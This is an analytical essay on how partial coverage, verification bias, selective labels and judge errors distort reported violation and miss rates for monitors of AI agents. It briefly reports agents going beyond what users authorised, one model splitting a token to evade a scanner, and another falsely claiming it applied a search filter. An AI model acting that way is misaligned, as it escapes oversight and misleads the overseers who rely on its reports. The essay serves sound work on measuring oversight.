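The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the Delphi-Facebook survey were too narrow to have any real chance of containing it. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Delphi-Facebook survey's effective sample size was less than 10 in April 2021. The CDC's count also has errors, and they allowed for errors of up to 10%. A 10% error would move the benchmark by less than 10 percentage points, which isn't enough to explain survey errors of 14 and 17 points.

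Education explains part of the error. People without a four-year college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Delphi-Facebook survey under-represented them by nearly 20 points even after weighting. The Census survey adjusted for education and still overestimated the vaccination rate by 14 points. As with the two action types in the example log, correcting for a recorded feature left much of the error.

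Unlike an oversight log with high coverage, a week of Delphi-Facebook responses covered only about one adult in a thousand. At that coverage, √((1 − f)/f) is about 32, so a correlation of roughly 0.01 produces an error of 17 points. In a log with 90% coverage and the example's violation rate, the same correlation would shift the rate by less than 0.06 points. The surveys show that a large sample doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, but it would take a much stronger selection effect to produce the same error in a log with high coverage. Such an effect is plausible when evaluators systematically skip the hard cases, whereas the election data contain no correlation as strong as −0.34.

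### High coverage and rare violations

High coverage keeps the error small in percentage points. That may be little comfort if the violations are so rare that a small error is many times the reported rate. Dividing the basic identity by E gives the error as a ratio:

true rate ÷ reported rate = 1 + (1 − f) × (k − 1)

where k is how many times as common violations are among unevaluated actions as among evaluated ones. In the example log k is 20, and the true rate is 2.9 times the reported one. For the true rate to be double the reported rate, k must be 11 at 90% coverage, 101 at 99% and 1,001 at 99.9%.

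At 99.9% coverage, the true violation rate is twice the reported rate if unevaluated actions are violations 1,001 times as often as evaluated ones. This is impossible when violations are common. If 1% of evaluated actions are violations, the rate among unevaluated actions can be at most 100 times as high, so the true rate is at most 1.1%. But if the reported rate is one in 20,000, a violation rate of about 5% among unevaluated actions is enough to make the true rate twice as high.

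OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents falls in this range, since it misses less than 0.1% of their traffic. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) gives the company's figures from March 2026. Over five months, the system had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's whole run on a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level.

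For illustration, assume that 0.1% of 20 million trajectories, or 20,000, were unmonitored. If these were like the monitored ones, about one would deserve a moderate alert. If 5% deserved one, that would be 1,000 missed cases, as many as the system found in all the monitored trajectories. Because many of the system's 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, a rate below 5% would be enough to match the number of genuine ones.

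No published evidence shows that the unmonitored runs were nearly that bad, and most custom setups may be ordinary. The calculation shows only that 99.9% coverage is not enough to establish the overall rate when the events are this rare. It also assumes that the monitor recognises misbehaviour in the runs it covers, and OpenAI's evidence for that is limited too. The absence of highest-severity alerts is even more sensitive to missing data, since a single such case in the unmonitored traffic would change the count from zero to one.

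A coverage figure also depends on what the organisation includes in the total, so a system can cover 99.9% of one kind of traffic and miss another kind entirely. OpenAI's figure described internal coding traffic. Later in the year, Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, reported on a three-week outside test, conducted partly to estimate how much of the company's agent activity was monitored. They found that when the test began, the system did not monitor reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

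### Trends

Managers often care more about whether a compliance rate is improving than about its level. A biased rate can still show the trend correctly if the bias stays the same. This requires (1 − f) × (U − E) to stay constant, where f is the share of actions evaluated, E is the compliance rate among evaluated actions, and U is the rate among unevaluated ones. An analyst can observe f and E but not U, and so cannot confirm from these data that the bias is constant.

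Suppose that in the month after the example log, the agent again takes 100,000 actions and commits 2,900 violations, but the operator has told the evaluator to give a verdict only when it is confident. The evaluator now abstains on 20,000 actions and finds 560 violations in the other 80,000.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 80% |
| Violations found | 900 | 560 |
| Reported compliance rate | 99.0% | 99.3% |
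| Violations among the unevaluated | 2,000 | 2,340 |
| True compliance rate | 97.1% | 97.1% |

The reported violation rate has fallen by 30% while the agent's behaviour has stayed the same. The difference is nearly seven times its standard error, so the apparent improvement would pass a standard significance test. If the agent had committed another 500 violations, all among the 20,000 unevaluated actions, the reported compliance rate would still be 99.3%, but the true rate would have dropped to 96.6%.

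In this example, an analyst who saw coverage fall would know to distrust the trend. But the trend can also mislead when coverage is steady, because the evaluator may skip different actions from one month to the next. For example, a new tool might replace an old one when the evaluator cannot judge the actions of either. Coverage would stay the same, but U could be much higher.

The operators of the Delphi-Facebook survey replied to an earlier version of the study by Bradley and colleagues in *Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021). They said the survey was meant to track changes, and argued that a biased survey can detect trends well if its bias changes slowly. They also argued that no single number, including Meng's correlation, can measure a dataset's quality for every purpose. In most states, the survey's estimates over time had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the CDC's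 figures.

They are right about the principle, but the vaccination data support it only weakly. The number of people with a first dose can only go up, so any survey whose estimates also rose would score well on this measure. The bias also changed over time. Bradley and colleagues found that the errors of the two large surveys grew from a few percentage points in January to 14 and 17 points in May, so both exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading. The survey's daily symptom reports support the principle better, because infections rose and fell. For much of the pandemic, states where more respondents knew someone who was ill also had more recorded cases.

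Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that Meng's correlation is hard to interpret when the recorded answers are wrong. The objection applies to oversight logs too. If an evaluator reviews violations but passes them, the total error combines wrong verdicts with missing ones, and a low correlation no longer means that the selection was sound.

### Rankings

Reported compliance rates are a fair way to compare agents only if the bias is similar for each. Suppose a second agent also takes 100,000 actions, but its evaluator reaches a verdict on 99% of them and finds that 2% of those are violations. Of the 1,000 unevaluated actions, 20% are violations, as in the example log. The second agent's reported compliance rate is 98.0%, compared with 99.0% for the first. Its true rate is higher, at 97.8% compared with 97.1%, but it looks worse because its evaluator found a larger share of its violations.

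In March 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. By May, the correlation had risen to 0.78. Reinhart and Tibshirani attribute the poor March result largely to the states' similar vaccination rates, which would have made them hard to rank even with unbiased data. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey did in March. The survey therefore contained far more information about rankings than an effective sample size below 10 suggests, though far less than 250,000 responses would normally provide. Agents whose reported compliance rates differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point are hard to rank for the same reason.

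Agents also tend to do different work, which can distort a ranking even if every action is judged correctly. Suppose two agents break the policy equally often on each type of action, at the true rates in the example log. If high-stakes actions make up 20% of one agent's work and 5% of the other's, their compliance rates are 97.1% and 99.1%. The same problem affects comparisons of coding agents. An agent can evade a code review only in a project that requires one, so a model used mostly for quick personal scripts will have a low evasion rate whatever its tendencies. A single user with strict review rules could account for a large share of another model's recorded evasions. Rates from separate, non-random sets of sessions therefore can't show which model is better behaved. That comparison requires running the models on the same tasks and judging the results in the same way.

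## Error rates measured only on flagged or blocked actions

Operators publish error rates for their evaluators as well as compliance rates for their agents. An evaluator's recall is the share of violations it catches, its miss rate is the share it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of compliant actions it wrongly flags or blocks. Calculating these rates requires knowing which actions were violations, but reviewers mostly investigate actions that a person or program has already flagged. The calculation therefore leaves out violations that nobody suspected, which makes recall too high.

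In the example log, recall measured only on the evaluated actions would be 100%, although oversight as a whole caught only 31% of the agent's violations.

### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. The definitive test for a disease is often invasive or expensive, so doctors mostly reserve it for patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a cancer scan and some then have a biopsy.

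| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found cancer | 50 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 91%. But only 10% of patients with normal scans had a biopsy, compared with 75% of those with abnormal scans, so most of the cancers the scan missed are not in the data.

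Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the biopsy results from each group to everyone in that group:

1. Of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans, 50 had cancer. At the same rate, about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans have it.
2. Of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans, 5 had cancer. At the same rate, 50 of all 400 have it.
3. The scan therefore detects about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%.

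The correction also raises the estimated share of healthy patients whom the scan correctly clears, from 58% to 91%. With the correction, the scan appears to miss many cancers but raise few false alarms, nearly the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

The correction assumes that biopsy results are missing at random once the scan result is known. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* explains that the method can also account for other recorded information, such as clinical findings. Suppose doctors ordered the 40 biopsies after normal scans because they had felt lumps that nobody recorded. Those 40 patients would be more likely to have cancer than the other 360, so the estimate of 50 cancers would be too high.

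Researchers have often overlooked the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, of which 26% had unrecognised verification bias. The bias also affects research on medical AI. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, identifies verification bias as the main limitation of those studies. Seven of them searched cancer registries for cases among women with negative results, while the other six counted only cancers that the screening had detected.

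### The same correction for an agent's actions

Suppose an agent other than the one in the example log takes 10,000 actions. A classifier flags 200 of them, and reviewers confirm that 100 are violations. The reviewers also check a random 1% of the 9,800 unflagged actions and find one more violation.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 200 | 9,800 |
| Checked by reviewers | 200 | 98 |
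| Violations found | 100 | 1 |
| Estimated violations in the whole group | 100 | 100 |

If an analyst pools all the checked actions, the classifier appears to have caught 100 of 101 violations, a recall of 99%. But each action in the random sample represents 100 unflagged ones, so the best estimate is that the classifier missed 100 violations and has a recall of 50%. The same correction lowers the estimated false-alarm rate from 51% (100 of 197 compliant actions) to 1% (100 of 9,800).

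Here the missing-at-random assumption holds by design, because the reviewers checked a random sample of the unflagged actions. If they had picked the 98 most suspicious ones instead, the assumption would fail, and multiplying by 100 would overstate the number of missed violations and understate recall.

The estimate of 50% is still very imprecise because it depends on a single violation. With one violation in a sample of 98, the 95% interval for the violation rate among unflagged actions runs from about 0.03% to 5.6%, or between 3 and 540 missed violations. Recall could therefore be anywhere from roughly 15% to 98%. The estimate would have been 33% if the reviewers had found two violations, and 100% if they had found none. Even with none, up to 360 missed violations, and a recall of only 22%, would have been plausible.

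Medical studies have the same weakness. Cronin and Vickers discuss a study of a test for cervical cancer in which 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. In their own simulation, they took one set of 5,000 patients and repeatedly used the same rule to select about 10% for the definitive test. The true accuracy score was 0.750, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over five repetitions, the corrected score ranged from 0.550 to 0.852.

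A common way to measure such uncertainty is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing data. It fails when the data contain no missed cases, because none of the new samples can contain one. The correction works much better once a study has found a reasonable number of missed cases. In a heart-disease study with 32 missed cases, changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved the corrected sensitivity of 65% by only three points.

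Some medical studies now plan for the problem. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* describes a study of rheumatic heart disease in which every child who screened positive and a random sample of those who screened negative had a confirmatory heart scan.

### Auto mode's 17% miss rate

Anthropic reports that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode misses 17% of "real overeager actions", in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The company tested the classifier on 52 such actions, taken from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It missed about nine of them, so the 95% confidence interval from sampling error alone is roughly 8% to 30%.

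That interval doesn't account for how the actions were selected for the test. A dangerous action that nobody noticed could not be among the 52. If the features that hid it from people would also hide it from the classifier, the true miss rate is above 17%. The test could also overstate the miss rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. An employee's denial is direct evidence about consent, so the test set may contain an unusually large share of disputes over consent, which are hard for the classifier.

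Anthropic also used this test set while designing the classifier, for example to decide how cautious its first stage should be. A classifier tends to perform better on cases used to design it than on new ones.

The reported false-alarm rate of 0.4% is more reliable than the miss rate. It comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, nearly all of which were presumably harmless. If a few dozen dangerous calls had passed unnoticed, counting them correctly would hardly change the false-alarm rate, but it could change the miss rate greatly, because they might outnumber the dangerous calls that the classifier caught.

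A test can avoid verification bias if the right answer is known for every action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of auto mode, using 128 requests that were deliberately vague about the scope or risk of the task. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped. The classifier never evaluated 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits to files inside the project. On the 160 it did evaluate, the miss rate was 70.3%. A test limited to evaluated actions would have understated the miss rate by about 11 percentage points.

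Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Anthropic's 17% to their much harder requests, so their results do not refute that figure. But they describe the 17% as a rate for production traffic, which is too generous. Anthropic measured it on 52 overeager actions, which it selected because someone had noticed them. The 10,000 calls behind the false-alarm rate did come from ordinary traffic.

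Evaluators also know which actions should be blocked when the attacks are synthetic, but the miss rate applies only to attacks of the kind tested. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In a later exercise with the safety organisation Apollo Research, it missed 7% of a different set of attacks after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

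### Comparing harm in flagged sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with manual approval. The comparison used sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

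These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, but comparing the safety of the two modes requires shares of all sessions. Converting them requires the flagging rate in each mode, which Anthropic does not give in its announcement. The table applies the published percentages to a hypothetical 100,000 sessions in each mode, using three hypothetical pairs of flagging rates.

| Sessions flagged, manual | Sessions flagged, auto | Seriously harmful flagged sessions, manual | Seriously harmful flagged sessions, auto |
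|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63 | 24 |
| 2% | 1% | 126 | 24 |
| 1% | 4% | 63 | 96 |

If the pipeline flags sessions in both modes at the same rate, manual approval has 2.6 times as many harmful sessions as auto mode, which matches the published gap. If it flags manual sessions twice as often, the ratio doubles to more than five. If it flags auto-mode sessions about 2.6 times as often, the two modes have equally many harmful sessions, and at four times as often, auto mode has more.

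Flagging rates could well differ, since auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, and a longer session includes more actions that might trigger a flag. The table also leaves out harmful sessions that the pipeline never flagged, and the pipeline may miss more of them in one mode than in the other.

The people using each mode may also differ. Auto mode was not yet the default in May and June, and Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions would have involved riskier work from the start, however well they reviewed it. Accounts that opt in to data use may also do less sensitive work than those that don't.

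Anthropic's controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers also favoured auto mode, which eases some of these doubts because the experiment did not depend on flags or on users' choice of mode. The gap among flagged sessions also appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than its size, and the percentages are not estimates of how often either mode causes serious harm.

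### Cases that employees had already reported

OpenAI says the monitor that watches its internal agents flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI, which researches AI governance, reports this claim in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* but objects that it reveals little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

Measuring a monitor only on reported cases can greatly overstate its recall, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, obvious in 200 and subtle in 800. The monitor catches all the obvious cases and a quarter of the subtle ones. That makes 400 in total, so its recall is 40%. If employees report 30 cases, all of them obvious, the monitor will have caught every reported case, and its recall will appear to be 100%.

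The reported cases give a fair estimate only if the monitor is as likely to catch the violations that employees notice as the ones they overlook. This is doubtful if the monitor and the employees rely on the same signs, such as an agent's open statement that it is bypassing a restriction. But employees sometimes have information that is not in the transcript. An engineer who finds a file missing may report a session that looks harmless to anyone reading it, and such a case would be harder for the monitor to catch.

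The number of reported cases also matters. A monitor with 75% recall would still catch all of ten typical cases about 6% of the time. A perfect score on a few cases therefore rules out a very poor monitor but cannot distinguish a good one from an excellent one. Even so, employees' reports are a better test than the monitor's own alerts because they can reveal cases the monitor missed. If employees had noticed several such cases unaided, OpenAI would have learned of a serious weakness.

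OpenAI's test of new safeguards for its long-running model had the same limitation. After pausing internal access to the model, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and reviewers judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. But OpenAI could replay only incidents it already knew about, and some of those had been easy to recognise. For example, the model that split an authentication token to get past a scanner had told the user in its comments why it was doing so. The same action without that explanation would be less likely to end up in the test set.

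GovAI also criticises how Anthropic reports on its internal monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but a later filter can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. If the monitors flagged 90% of attacks and the filter discarded a third of those, only 60% would reach a reviewer. GovAI therefore recommends that companies report the share of attacks that reach human review and the share that reviewers then escalate.

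### What blocked actions would have done

Reviewers can investigate the consequences of an unflagged action that ran, but a blocked action had none to investigate. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them, so the judge's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

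When a monitor blocks 300 transfers, the log is the same whether the monitor prevented 300 harmful transfers or raised 300 false alarms. A reviewer can narrow the possible number of false alarms when the rule concerns the proposal itself. For example, a transfer above an approved limit breaks the rule whether or not it runs. Other rules depend on facts that the log may lack, such as whether the recipient was a genuine supplier.

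Predicting the harm a blocked action would have done is harder than judging whether it broke a rule. Anthropic describes a case in which auto mode stopped an agent from killing processes on about two thousand pods, the small units into which a computing cluster divides its work. The agent had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training runs. The prediction is convincing because such commands usually work, but not all of them do. In one of OpenAI's replays, a model's command to kill every process it could on a pod timed out without running. If a monitor had blocked it, the operator would probably have counted it as a prevented disaster.

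Counting blocks also exaggerates the harm prevented when an agent retries. Claude Code stops the agent or hands control to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so repeated attempts at one harmful act can produce several blocks. An operator can run a blocked command in a copy of the original environment to see its effects, but the copy may be inexact. OpenAI notes that the model did not always repeat its misbehaviour in replays.

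Some kinds of action never run, and no statistical correction can recover their outcomes from the log. Auto mode's classifier, for example, is designed never to approve "hard deny" actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that standard corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of being observed, and gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. The paper suggests accepting the experts' judgement wherever they almost always agree, which is reasonable if the agreement reflects knowledge. In an oversight log, the same approach would count a classifier as correct about a harmless command that it always blocks.

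Selective labels also cause problems when an operator trains a new classifier on past reviews. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (a trace of the heart's electrical activity) whether a patient would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The training data came only from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive examination of the arteries. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 for patients who had this examination, but only between 0.381 and 0.478 for those who had not.

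Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to the doctors' reasons for testing. A patient with a normal-looking trace usually had the invasive examination only if something else, such as severe symptoms, worried the doctor. Normal traces therefore went with disease more often among tested patients than among patients in general, and the models learned that link. Part of the drop may also come from a different outcome measure. The untested patients had no diagnosis, so the researchers used serious heart events within 30 days instead. A classifier for agent actions could learn a similar false pattern if ordinary-looking commands reached reviewers only after a complaint.

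Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but that an accuracy figure based only on observed outcomes may be wrong for the cases that matter most to a regulator.

### Comparing monitors without knowing what they prevented

An operator can test a new classifier on an old log, but the log records outcomes only for actions the old monitor allowed. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem from work on small loans. When loan officers approved an application that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right. When they refused one that the model would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Similarly, an old log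 can show whether a stricter classifier would have caught more violations, but not whether a more lenient one would have been right to allow what the old monitor blocked.

Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), proved that a randomised trial can reveal the difference between two decision systems' error rates even when neither rate can be known. They studied human decision-makers with and without AI advice, but the same reasoning applies to two monitors. If an operator randomly assigned 10,000 proposed actions to each monitor, and reviewers correctly judged every action that ran, the operator could estimate the difference between the monitors' error rates.

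| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Blocked | 300 | 400 |
| Violations that ran | 120 | 60 |
| Compliant actions that ran | 9,580 | 9,540 |

Random assignment gave both monitors about the same number of potential violations. Monitor B let 60 fewer of them run, so it must have blocked 60 more. It also let 40 fewer compliant actions run, so it raised 40 more false alarms. The operator can decide whether catching 60 more violations is worth 40 more interruptions.

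Each monitor's own recall remains uncertain. If none of the 300 actions that A blocked were violations, its recall is zero. If all of them were, A caught 300 of 420 violations, or 71%. For B, the range is 50% to 86%.

The method assumes that an action's outcome depends only on whether it runs, not on which monitor allowed it or what happened to other actions. Agents often violate the last condition, because a blocked agent usually tries something else. The operator can instead assign each whole session to one of the two monitors and compare the harm in each group. That comparison is fair, but it no longer separates correct blocks from false alarms, because agents under different monitors go on to propose different actions.

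## Wrong verdicts on hard actions when every action must be judged

An operator can raise coverage to 100% by forbidding the evaluator to abstain. But evaluators often skip the actions they can't judge well, so forcing a verdict turns some missing verdicts into wrong ones.

Suppose the operator in the example log makes the evaluator judge the 10,000 actions it had skipped. The evaluator catches 40% of the 2,000 violations among them and raises no false alarms.

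| | Abstention allowed | Every action judged |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 100% |
| Violations found | 900 | 1,700 |
| Violations without a verdict | 2,000 | 0 |
| Violations judged compliant | 0 | 1,200 |
| Reported violation rate | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| True violation rate | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The reported rate is now closer to the truth, and the operator learns of 800 more violations. But the log no longer has the 10,000 blanks that showed an analyst which actions were unresolved. Unless the operator marks which verdicts were forced, the 1,200 violations wrongly judged compliant look the same as the 97,100 actions correctly judged compliant.

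An evaluator under pressure to decide will probably also raise some false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 15% of the 8,000 compliant actions, those 1,200 false alarms would offset the 1,200 missed violations, and the reported violation rate would be correct at 2.9%. With more false alarms, the reported rate would be too high.

### Forced verdicts that are guesses

An evaluator that catches 40% of hard violations may have no ability to recognise them. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) took clean runs of a simulated customer-support agent and inserted a single faulty step into copies of them. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model judge that received only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault. It received the same text for the clean runs and flagged them just as often, so it can't have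 detected the faults. When the same model checked each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

If the forced verdicts in the example log were guesses of this kind, the evaluator would also flag 40% of the compliant actions. That would add 3,200 false alarms and raise the reported violation rate to 4.9%. An operator who tested the evaluator only on known violations would see 40% of them flagged whether or not the verdicts were guesses.

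The direction of the errors can depend on the judge model. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on 931 human-labelled runs of phone-operating agents. Nearly all the judging methods failed on the hardest cases, and different underlying models tended to make opposite mistakes. An operator who switches judge models could therefore go from overestimating a rate to underestimating it, even if the agent hasn't changed.

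When several judges vote, they can tie, and someone has to decide how to score the ties. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had four model judges assess two customer-service agents, and the judges split two against two on 27% of conversations. On retail tasks, the panel's estimate of the gap between the agents was off by 0.5 percentage points when ties counted as failures, but the estimate was 8.3 points too high when ties counted as successes.

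### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An analyst who knows how often an evaluator errs can correct the rate for it. This takes two numbers:

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of violations that the evaluator judges to be violations.
- **Specificity** is the share of compliant actions that it judges to be compliant.

The judged violation rate combines correctly flagged violations with false alarms:

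judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from a screening test:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 8% of an agent's actions as violations. The true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 ÷ 0.75, which is 4%. The judged rate is twice the true rate because false alarms add 4.8 percentage points and missed violations remove only 0.8. With these error rates, the judged rate is too high whenever fewer than 20% of actions are violations.

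The denominator is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that flags violations and compliant actions equally often. Mohammadi's judge had an index of zero on the faults it couldn't see, so the formula would divide by zero, and no other correction could work because the verdicts contain no information about those faults.

When violations are rare, small errors in the judge's specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. If the specificity were 97% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 6.5%, and at 93% it would be 1.4%. Operators usually estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample of cases that people have also judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of this sample. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 calibration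 cases to narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. An interval that wide would be of little use for a log with a true violation rate of 2.9%.

### Error rates that vary with the action

With forced verdicts, the evaluator in the example log catches 1,700 of 2,900 violations, a sensitivity of 58.6%, and its specificity is 100%. The correction divides the observed rate of 1.7% by 0.586, which gives the true rate of 2.9%. This requires knowing the sensitivity, which is difficult to determine.

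If the operator calibrates the evaluator on actions it would judge even if it could skip them, the evaluator's sensitivity appears to be 100% and the corrected rate stays at 1.7%. Calibrating only on the hard actions gives a sensitivity of 40% and a corrected rate of 4.3%. Each sensitivity is accurate for the actions used to measure it. The corrected rate is right only if the calibration sample has the same mix of easy and hard violations as the log, but the operator doesn't know how many hard violations the log contains.

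Lee, Zeng and colleagues favour the Rogan–Gladen correction partly because it can remain unbiased when the calibration cases differ from the new ones, for example in how common violations are. It does not correct for a change in sensitivity or specificity.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of the resulting error. Their paper concerns the success rates of agents, but the algebra is the same for violations. Let T be the true rate, let S and C be the sensitivity and specificity on the new agent's actions, and let S₀ and C₀ be the values from calibration. With enough data, the error of the corrected rate is

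error = [T × (S − S₀) + (1 − T) × (C₀ − C)] ÷ (S₀ + C₀ − 1)

Putting the new agent's judged rate into the correction and subtracting T gives this result. With calibration on easy actions, the error for the example log is 0.029 × (0.586 − 1), or −1.2 percentage points. With calibration on hard actions, it is 0.029 × (0.586 − 0.4) ÷ 0.4, or about +1.3 points. A low Youden's index magnifies the error from any mismatch. When violations are rare, a mismatch in specificity usually causes more error than one in sensitivity, because specificity applies to nearly all the actions.

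The correction can also rank two agents in the wrong order if the difference between their errors is larger than the true difference between them. Asking a judge several times and taking the majority does not reliably help, because it makes the judge's more likely verdict even more likely, whether or not that verdict is right. If a judge has a 40% chance of catching each hard violation on each independent attempt, a majority of three attempts catches only 35%.

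### Evidence that judges' error rates vary

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs of web-browsing agents, and experts labelled each run a success or a failure. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the benchmark's public data that grouped the runs by length. Sensitivity here means the share of successful runs that a judge recognised as successful.

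| Judge | Shortest third of runs | Long or capped runs |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

Calibrating a judge on three of the four agents and applying the correction to the fourth gave errors ranging from −18.6 to +9.7 percentage points.

Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they say it does not show that length causes the drop. Long runs may involve harder tasks. Lù and colleagues' results by task type fit that explanation. One version of their GPT-4o judge recognised 89.1% of successes on general website tasks but 55.8% on complex office tasks. Ameur and colleagues have planned an experiment on length but not yet run it. In a different benchmark, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges also did worse on the longest runs, but they had trouble with short runs too and did best on medium-length ones.

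A judge with low sensitivity in this table rejects many successful runs. The equivalent mistake in an oversight log is a false alarm on a compliant action, so these figures do not show that judges miss more violations in long sessions. But the judges in AgentRewardBench also accepted many failures. At least 30% of the runs that each judge called successful were failures according to the experts, often because the judge accepted the agent's own account. In one case, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, never succeeded and then wrote that it had. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run.

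Li found that judges' error rates also vary between versions of an agent. Three current model judges assessed code changes from 35 coding agents on 250 programming tasks, and software tests determined which changes were correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95.0% of failed changes, depending on the agent. All three judges tended to accept failures from stronger agents more often, even when Li compared agents on the same tasks. If the same is true of violations, a calibration made on last year's agent will overstate how many of this year's violations the judge catches.

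Li then corrected each new version's score with the error rates from the previous version. The correction made the score less accurate in 59 of 60 comparisons and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase was noise, magnified by the judges' low Youden's indices. In simulations where a judge's error rates did not depend on the agent, the correction increased the average error by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. With a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, the average error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points, though an outage left that judge's data incomplete. The correction therefore doesn't always do serious harm, but an operator can't assume that old error rates still apply.

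### Calibration for separate groups of actions

The natural remedy is to estimate separate error rates for different kinds of action. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) groups cases by the judge's confidence and estimates the judge's error rates within each group. In the paper's tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to roughly 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

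Dividing runs into finer groups requires more labels. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 categories by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 human-labelled runs, only 21% of the new agent's runs fell into categories with enough labels to estimate both error rates. With 4,800, only about 80% did. Errors were much smaller when people judged a random sample of the new agent's own runs.

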